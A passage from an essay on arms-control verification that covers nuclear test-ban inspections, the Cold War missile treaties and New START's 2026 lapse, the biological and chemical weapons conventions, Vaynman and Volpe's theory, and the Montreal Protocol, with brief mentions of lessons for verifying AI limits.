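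Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Kennedy that December and agreed to two or three inspections. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, attributed Khrushchev's belief that the United States would accept this number to a misunderstanding, and repeated Dean's figure of eight to ten. To Khrushchev, it may well have looked as if the Americans were raising their demand after a deal had been made. He replied that he thought inspections unnecessary and had offered them only to reach an agreement.

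By February 1963 Washington had lowered its demand to seven inspection visits a year. In April Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev in a joint letter that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". According to the letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Moscow wanted to fix the number before the procedures, and the West wanted the reverse. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report from that month, mentions a further Western idea of about 30 visits over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

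The attempt to ban all nuclear tests failed. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reports that on 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would allow no inspections. At the same meeting the Western side offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors. The American, British and Soviet governments signed it on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Underground tests stayed legal and became routine, and the National Security Archive concludes that in this way the treaty helped the superpowers keep developing weapons.

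A rough calculation shows what the extra four visits would have bought. Take Foster's higher figure and let intelligence explain half the events, which leaves 25. Suppose that six of these are secret tests, about the number American designers thought they needed to turn one new device into a crude weapon. Suppose also that inspectors pick sites at random and always recognise a test site when they reach it. With three visits, the chance of finding at least one of the tests is

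1 − (19/25 × 18/24 × 17/23) ≈ 0.58.

With seven visits, the chance of detection is about 90%, and with ten about 97%. If there is only one test, the chance is 12% with three visits and 28% with seven. Real inspectors would do better than random selection by choosing the most suspicious events, but worse whenever they reached the right place and found nothing. Dean also thought the United States would never dare to use its last visit, so a quota of three a year would in practice mean about one.

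### How much verification is enough

The calculation cannot show that 90% is enough and 58% too little. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on how states might check limits on AI, describes both figures, three visits and seven, as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. That is slightly unfair to Dean, whose figures did follow from the number of earthquakes, although seismology did not require one visit for every five events.

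Officials in Washington could not agree on a number. In early February 1963 official policy was ten, but Foster thought six would be enough. At a White House meeting on 18 February, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, suggested "6 or 8 to 10", according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). The CIA director, John McCone, believed that the Soviet Union could carry out a useful series of tests without the proposed system detecting them.

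In *The Politics of Verification*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (2003) traces these disputes from the Eisenhower administration to the Clinton administration and finds that American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that made a stable agreement harder to reach. As Daley summarises her history, instruments narrow the range of reasonable answers, and politicians choose within it. Some politicians also exploited real uncertainty about whether a state could hide a nuclear test. A state can muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but it would have to dig the cavity unnoticed, in suitable rock, and keep the radioactive gas from leaking out. Opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheating state would manage all this, and they treated any remaining chance of evasion as reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters pointed to the difficulties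 and to the consequences of being caught.

In *The politics of verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) accuse opponents in later test-ban talks of misrepresenting the uncertainties, and say the main obstacle to tighter limits was the unwillingness of several American administrations. An official American paper from the Johnson years, in the LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, instead attributes the 1963 failure to disagreement over verification.

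Neither explanation fits July 1963 very well. Even if Kennedy had decided that three visits were enough, there was no longer an offer for him to accept. In a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the American scholar Allan Krass writes that Americans sincerely believed a promise to disarm was empty unless they could check it, while Soviet officials just as sincerely saw checks without disarmament as espionage. Gromyko had made much the same objection against Baruch in 1946.

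### What the later treaties counted

The treaties that followed limited things the other side could count, and the list grew as the means of counting improved.

| Agreement | In force | What it limited | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–77 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Declarations, inspections, monitors at a factory gate |
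| START | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Declarations, inspections, data from test flights |
| New START | 2011–26 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Declarations, inspections |

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced their first agreements in 1972. Negotiators chose to count launchers, meaning silos and the tubes on submarines. A crew can hide a missile in a shed, but a silo takes months to dig and shows up in satellite pictures. The texts call satellites and similar equipment "national technical means" of verification, a phrase SIPRI traces to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of the same year. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment. But no satellite could see inside a missile. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and their stocks of long-range warheads grew by thousands while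 the launcher limits held.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 dealt with smaller missiles on trucks, which could move at night and avoid detection by satellite, so the treaty provided for inspectors. They watched the destruction of about 2,700 missiles, and each side posted a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories.

START, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range weapons and required its parties to share data from missile test flights. It counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, whatever the missile actually carried. New START (2010) replaced this rule with a count of the actual warheads. The two governments exchanged figures on their forces twice a year, and every missile and bomber had its own identification number. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors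 picked a missile, the hosts removed its nose cone and covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the shapes under the covers, which hid the warheads' design.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in verifying compliance with the INF Treaty, START or New START. There were a few known attempts at serious violations, and the other side detected all of them. Other attempts may have gone unnoticed, but a large missile force would be hard to hide for decades.

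### Why arms control is so rare

These treaties are exceptions. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so seldom agree to stop arms races, which often cost both sides fortunes and leave them about where they started. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state could remove that fear by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see things that would help their own side win a war.

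An agreement must therefore give the inspecting state enough access to catch a breach, but not so much that it would rather break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

The two-state example used earlier gives a much simplified version of their model. A state there kept the limit if δ ≥ 1/(1 + q), where δ is the weight it gives to next year and q is the yearly chance that the other side discovers a breach. Rearranging gives the lower threshold:

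q ≥ 1/δ − 1.

With δ at 0.8, q must be at least 0.25. Now suppose that only inspectors can supply q. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 to the inspecting state. Returning to an open arms race is worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10, plus any military advantage from what its inspectors saw. Write that advantage as c × q, where c is large if many other secrets lie near the thing being counted. The inspecting state stays in the agreement only if 15 ≥ 10 + cq, which gives the upper threshold:

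q ≤ 5/c.

If c is 10, any level of access q from 0.25 to 0.5 can support a deal. The upper threshold falls as c rises, and it meets the lower one when c is 20. If c is 25, the upper threshold is only 0.2, so no level of access can support a deal. Inspectors would see either too little to deter cheating or so much that the inspected state would have to fear an attack.

Iraq in the 1990s was such a case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that handled his personal security. Coe and Vaynman argue that he was protecting his life rather than weapons, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The US government took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

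States can solve this problem by using satellites and spies to supply q without any access, or by negotiating inspections with a lower c. Coe and Vaynman use SALT I as an example of relying on satellites and spies. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed on a similar limit in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The case fits their theory but doesn't prove it, because the balance of forces had also changed. The Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles in 1964, when a freeze would have preserved its inferiority, but it had caught up by 1972.

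The INF talks are a better test because the missiles stayed the same between the two rounds. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for constant access to a single production site. They also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The two sides agreed to this arrangement, which would miss some violations but reveal far less sensitive information.

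Still, part of the change took place in Moscow, where Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which was embarrassing but not dangerous. If the upper threshold can move because new leaders think differently about the same factories, it depends on the will of governments as well as on the technology.

Coe and Vaynman also derive that if inspection exposed no other secrets, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat and however slow the victim's response. Perfect monitoring would reveal a breach at once, leaving the victim no worse off than in an arms race without an agreement. This assumes that a state that keeps the agreement stays as ready to respond as it would have been otherwise, which would not be true of a government that had closed its factories and dismissed its engineers.

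### How the limits lapsed

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile at a range that the INF Treaty forbade. Russia denied the accusation. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the charge rested on American intelligence. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. It also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

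Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The United States and Russia extended the treaty by five years in 2021, the only extension its text allowed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Russia also stopped sending data but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits, and both countries said they continued to do so.

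Putin later offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer, and New START ended on 5 February 2026. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Trump called the treaty a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated". The American under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, objected that it covered neither Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons nor China. Russia replied that a wider treaty would have to include Britain and France.

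China has refused to join. Its arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), and may reach about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each.

The day after New START expired, the Kremlin said that both sides saw the need for talks as soon as possible. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed Washington for the lapse, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. By late September there were still no negotiations, and the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, blamed the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with either Russia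 or China.

Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two countries first make deep cuts. But that same morning, Trump told an interviewer that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons before it stopped building its own, and that this was hard for him to do.

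### Missiles as easy to count as before

Satellites in 2026 could see missile silos far better than satellites in 1972 could, so the missiles had not become harder to count. Checking the limit on warheads required inspectors, because satellites cannot see under a nose cone, but both governments knew the inspection methods, which had worked for years.

Coe and Vaynman's theory explains part of what happened. By early 2023 Ukrainian drones had struck Russian bomber bases, and Russia regarded the United States as a party to the war. Inspections of the same bases had become more dangerous for Russia, so the upper threshold fell even though the technology had not changed. That explains why Russia shut the inspectors out, but not why the United States also let the limits lapse. American officials could reasonably dislike a promise they could no longer check on the ground, but the main reason they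 gave was China, and inspections in Russia would not have addressed that concern.

In terms of the two-state example, q had hardly changed, but Washington's payoff from mutual restraint had fallen because a third state was arming. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers had always used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. If so, a treaty between them was likely to lose its appeal once an outside challenger grew strong.

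Whether each country could check on the other affected which limits they accepted. They left out underground tests in 1963 and warheads in 1972, neither of which the other side could have checked. They sometimes agreed to limit what they could count, and they kept those limits for as long as both wanted them.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s capped the great powers' large warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. The same governments never agreed to limit aircraft, which civilian factories could build quickly. In December 1934, when its rivals could still count its battleships from the quayside, Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty.

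## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

Missile silos are distinctive, but a plant that makes biological or chemical weapons can look just like one that makes vaccines or pesticides. Governments have still banned both kinds of weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, inspectors visit ordinary factories, and members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. If technology decides which treaties are possible, it is hard to see why two such similar technologies ended up under such different treaties.

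Both treaties extended the Geneva Protocol of 1925, in which governments agreed not to use these weapons in war. The protocol let governments keep stocks of the weapons, and many reserved the right to use them in retaliation.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful justification. They also give up the means of delivering them, and they may not help anyone else obtain either. By 2022 the treaty had 184 members, according to CBW Events.

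The central rule, which specialists call the general purpose criterion, forbids states from holding any relevant material except for a permitted purpose, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. As Guthrie explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the ban therefore covers even germs not yet discovered. But it also makes a breach depend on a government's intent, which an outsider cannot determine by testing a sample.

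A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but only Russia has done so. In 2022 it accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it for an investigation.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of how technology affects arms control, reports that the negotiators deliberately left out verification because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors on its territory. The United States was willing to accept this. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and officials who saw little military use for such weapons assumed that Moscow would have little reason to cheat.

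Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines, as cover for a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, but no leader in Moscow admitted to it until President Yeltsin did in 1992.

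That was 17 years after the treaty entered into force. In the two-state example, if a breach is certain to be discovered, but only after 17 years, a government keeps the limit only if its δ is at least 0.96. The actual deterrent was weaker still, because the example assumes that the victim will respond by building the weapon too, and the United States did not want to. Secrecy also misled the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, believed that the Americans were cheating too until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991.

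### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995 the BWC's members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits. Delegations disagreed even on basic points. A draft from the negotiating body, the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), puts square brackets around wording not yet agreed, including the 60-day deadline for a state's first declaration and the mention of an organisation to receive it.

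In July 2001 the United States rejected the chairman's compromise text. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe cite negotiators who similarly argued that suitable equipment had spread to "almost every corner of the world", so only very intrusive inspections could verify the ban.

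These objections are consistent, since visits limited enough to protect secrets might well be too limited to find a weapon. But many of America's allies were ready to accept the text, and the United States had particular secrets to protect. In September 2001 American journalists revealed that the CIA had built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. Officials said both projects were defensive, but visitors could easily have taken them for breaches.

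### Another attempt, in 2026

Members returned to the question in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The conference's president, the Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, describes this in a United Nations transcript as the end of a 21-year deadlock. Members hoped the group, which decides by consensus, would finish in 2025, but its session that December closed without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

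Members now generally agree that the next review conference, in 2027, should create another working group on compliance and verification, but they disagree about what it should discuss. CBW Events reported that in February 2026 the United States wanted to limit it to the duties not to have biological weapons and to destroy any that exist. Other delegations wanted it to cover more of the treaty, including the promise of cooperation in peaceful biology. In August the United States also raised questions about the words "legally binding". A compromise described in a United Nations transcript of that session would let the group discuss forbidden activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery.

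By the end of August delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But agreement on individual paragraphs binds nobody until the members adopt the whole report, and any member can block it. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes export restrictions as still deeply contested, with some members wanting easier access to biological materials and others insisting on their right to refuse a sale.

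The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, told delegates in August that the matter was urgent, citing reports that people had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December (United Nations, *Session Program*, 2026). If it succeeds, the treaty would gain a scientific advisory body and more talks about verification, but no inspectors.

### How the chemical treaty works

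The CWC entered into force in April 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. The CWC uses the same general purpose criterion as the BWC, but it created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW employs about 500 people, whereas the BWC has a support unit of about four.

The negotiators sorted the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how useful they are in peacetime. Members must declare the plants that handle more than certain amounts of these chemicals.

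| Type of chemical | Examples | Peaceful use | Yearly amount above which a state must declare a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Almost none | 100 g made (with a national limit of 1 tonne held) |
| Schedule 2 | Some ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas | Limited | 1 kg to 1 tonne made, processed or used, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale industry | 30 tonnes made |
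| Most other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Very wide | 200 tonnes made |

Chlorine is too common to be on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, though Vaynman and Volpe wrongly put it in Schedule 3. Using it as a weapon still breaches the convention.

Inspectors compare a plant's equipment and records with its declaration and may take samples to confirm that it is not making a Schedule 1 chemical. They give 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five days for a Schedule 3 plant. Before the pandemic, they carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year among roughly 5,000 plants, so they visited the average plant about once in twenty years and riskier plants more often.

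Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, together some 94% of the total. Both missed the original 2007 deadline for destroying their stocks and the extended deadline of 2012. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States, the last of the eight, in July 2023. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction. No other treaty has eliminated the entire declared stock of a whole class of weapon under international supervision.

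### The inspection nobody has requested

Inspectors who visit only declared plants can miss a secret one, as happened with Iraq's uranium. The CWC therefore lets any member ask the OPCW for a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. But the host may "manage" the inspectors' access by covering equipment or locking papers in a safe.

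No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal what its spies know, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would look foolish and the suspect would look innocent. Dean expected the same reluctance over test-ban visits in 1963. Challenge inspections might still deter cheating if governments believed that somebody would eventually request one, but they have less reason to believe this after almost thirty years without a request.

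### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the CWC in 2013 only after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and shipped them out for destruction within a year. But its declaration was incomplete. International investigators later found that Syrian government forces had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018.

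In November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team that was identifying who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's members voted to give the OPCW that task, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step made President Assad give up what he had kept of his chemical weapons program. A Syrian government first offered the inspectors full cooperation after rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and by then the OPCW suspected there were more than 100 sites to examine.

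Russia's own case involves much smaller quantities. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, Russian operatives used the nerve agent Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Russia denies this. *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven scientists and two laboratories, accusing them of helping to develop that agent and a chemical believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. A poisoning takes grams or less, and declarations measured in kilograms and tonnes were never likely to reveal such small amounts.

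The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has been much more effective at removing battlefield arsenals than at stopping a government that wants to keep a small stock. In both countries, other states discovered the breach because somebody used the weapon, but they had no penalty that could change the government's mind.

### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties determine which technologies make it hardest to strike Coe and Vaynman's balance between catching breaches and protecting secrets.

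One is distinguishability, meaning how easily other states can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military and civilian versions come from the same kind of plant, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast a state could convert one version into the other. A battleship is easy to distinguish from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and armour. Sarin is harder to identify by sight because it is a clear, colourless, odourless liquid, like the common industrial chemical ethylene glycol. If a technology is hard to distinguish, other states need more intrusive checks.

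Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and is cheap to adopt. High integration makes inspections riskier for the host country. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft, but one in a drone factory may learn about many other drones and pick up trade secrets.

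Vaynman and Volpe combine the two properties to predict what kind of agreement states can reach.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, with few limits on how states check. 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements possible if states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. 16 cases, including warships and aircraft |
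| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements possible with intrusive inspections or a narrow ban. 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology | A "dead zone" where agreements almost always fail. 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and biotechnology since 1953 |

They tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies changed over time, so they split these by period, which gave 29 cases. They rated each case high or low on both properties, then examined which limits governments had discussed and how governments had planned to check compliance.

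Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in the dead zone, the BWC. Where weapons were easy to recognise but widely used, states often did without inspectors, as in the naval treaties. States reached agreements on three of the six technologies that were hard to distinguish but little integrated. They reached none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles, though Vaynman and Volpe think other factors made limits on the last two unattractive.

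Arms control in space is the best support for the theory, because the technology changed while the main rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s, intelligence agencies could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and satellites had few uses. The two superpowers agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, without inspectors. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses relied widely on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Bad relations cannot be the whole explanation, since the two superpowers signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

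The superpowers could limit missiles in 1972 but not in 1964, and better satellites may not be the only reason. Vaynman and Volpe say the missiles had changed too. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flight, but by the early 1970s it kept its missiles, unlike its space rockets, in silos.

The dataset warrants caution because Vaynman and Volpe, who compiled it, also devised the theory, and because several of the technologies in the dead zone, such as motor vehicles, were never the subject of serious arms talks. They did leave out components and general-purpose technologies such as semiconductors and electricity, which governments had little reason to want to limit. Including these would have made arms control in the dead zone look even rarer.

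Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology determines whether states cooperate. They argue that it makes some agreements harder "all else being equal", but that politics still matters. Germany after the First World War is an extreme example. The victors sent inspectors into a country with 7,000 factories, many able to make both civilian goods and arms. Germany had to let them in because it had lost the war. Even so, Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone.

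### The same ratings and two different treaties

The theory has trouble explaining the difference between chemical technology and biotechnology, a comparison that should suit it. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and post-1953 biotechnology identical ratings. In both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and integration is low in the military and high in the civilian economy. Yet they place chemical technology among the technologies where inspections are possible and biotechnology in the dead zone.

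Vaynman and Volpe justify this by asking which kind of secret worried governments more. Armed forces had little to fear from chemical inspections. The chemical industry was old, had few secrets left and already had government inspectors in its plants, while biotechnology firms were making new discoveries and guarded them closely. This is a sensible account of what happened around 2001, but it does not follow from the two ratings, because Vaynman and Volpe had to look at the politics first to decide whether military or civilian integration should count.

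The desire to protect the biotechnology industry explains less well why the BWC's negotiators left out inspectors in 1972, because that industry hardly existed then. Scientists developed the main technique for genetic engineering in 1973, and the first genetically engineered drug reached the American market in 1982. Soviet secrecy and American indifference to biological weapons explain the decision better.

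Part of the theory might hold with a finer measure of the technology. Armies need chemical agents by the tonne, so inspectors can look for large flows of particular ingredients. Germs multiply a million-fold in twenty doublings, so a state could destroy its stock before inspectors arrived and grow another from a small sample. Tracking quantities, as the IAEA does for plutonium, can't work for such a material. A ban on biological weapons is therefore harder to verify than one on chemical weapons, even though both technologies count as "hard to distinguish".

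### Moscow, industry and military value

The end of the Cold War explains the timing of the chemical treaty better than technology does. Western governments had demanded compulsory inspections since the talks began in 1980. The Soviet Union accepted them in 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, although chemical plants had become no easier to inspect. But the biological protocol failed despite friendlier relations, when the United States rejected it ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

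Industry influenced the form of both treaties. Chemical companies helped write inspection rules that protected their trade secrets, and American producers lobbied the Senate to approve the CWC, partly because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that don't join. Even so, Vaynman and Volpe report that governments had to persuade the chemical industry to accept intrusive checks. Biotechnology companies strongly opposed inspections, and the US government tried less hard to persuade them, perhaps because it had biodefence secrets of its own to protect.

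The military value of the weapons best explains why the two bans separated. Around 1970 diplomats were discussing them together. Generals regarded germs as slow and unpredictable, so Western governments would accept a ban they could not check. Those governments took chemical weapons more seriously and would not give them up without inspectors, which delayed that treaty by two decades. Technology had some influence, since a weapon's usefulness depends partly on how it works. But the United States and the Soviet Union had access to much the same biology in 1972 and reached opposite conclusions about its military value.

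The BWC may also be a limit that mostly held even though cheating was easy to hide. Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and in CBW Events Guthrie gives the treaty much of the credit. Whether it deserves that credit is hard to establish, because most governments may have agreed with Nixon that the weapons were of little use and not wanted them anyway.

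## The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals

Western governments gave up germ weapons partly because their generals saw little use for them. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were harder to give up because companies profited from them and households across the rich world relied on them. Yet the Montreal Protocol of 1987 has limited them more thoroughly than any other treaty has limited a profitable civilian technology. Under it, governments have phased out 99.5% of CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

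### From the 1985 convention to the 1987 protocol

American chemists developed CFCs around 1930 as a coolant for refrigerators, to replace gases that could poison people or catch fire. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, aerosol cans and plastic foam, and to clean electronic parts. CFCs react with very little, so they last for decades in the air and drift up into the stratosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, worked out that ultraviolet light there breaks the molecules apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions leave it unchanged. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts and weaken the immune system, as Braun (2023) explains in *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*.

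American and Western European companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest producer, DuPont, supplied about a quarter and opposed controls for years. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978. After that, further limits looked unlikely, and DuPont cut back its search for substitutes.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which set no limits on any chemical. According to WMO, the UN's weather agency, it provided a framework for research, observation and scientific assessment. It also set out a procedure for adding protocols later. In May, British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen steeply each spring since the 1970s, an "ozone hole" that nobody had predicted.

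In the talks that followed, the United States wanted deep cuts, while the European Community preferred to cap production. DuPont supported an international limit in 1986. American producers had reason to prefer this to a purely American law, which would have left the rest of the market to their foreign rivals. On 16 September 1987, 24 states and the European Community signed the protocol, before scientists had established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole.

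### Limits that members can tighten

The protocol limits each member's production and its consumption, which it defines as

consumption = production + imports − exports.

Both are totals that weight each chemical by how much ozone it can destroy, so a government can choose which uses to cut first. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty, so those sales counted against the exporter's limit.

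The first schedule only required industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by 1998. In 1990 members agreed on a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They could move quickly because the protocol lets them tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list through an adjustment, which needs no new ratification. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can pass an adjustment, provided it includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer members. It binds everyone after six months, including those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members adopted the Kigali Amendment, on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), in 2016, and in July 2026 the Ozone Secretariat was still urging 25 of them to ratify it.

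Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten more years to meet the limits. In 1990 members set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of converting factories and training technicians. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members had promised this money. In November 2026 members agreed on a fund budget of $695 million for 2027–29, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, put the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

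Members also may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and this ban later expanded to products that contain them, such as refrigerators. A non-member is exempt if it shows that it keeps to the treaty's limits. Members considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They dropped the idea because customs officers could not tell from the finished product how a factory had cleaned it.

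### The state of the ozone layer

Every UN member state has joined the protocol. The ozone layer responds slowly because the chemicals last so long. Their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. It is still the latest assessment published in full, as the complete 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

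The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to whether the treaty works. The hole was small in 2025, but in 2026 it was the seventh largest since satellite measurements began in 1979, averaging about 25 million square kilometres in September and October. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. A NASA-linked scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimated that the hole would have been roughly 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres (1 to 2 million square miles) larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

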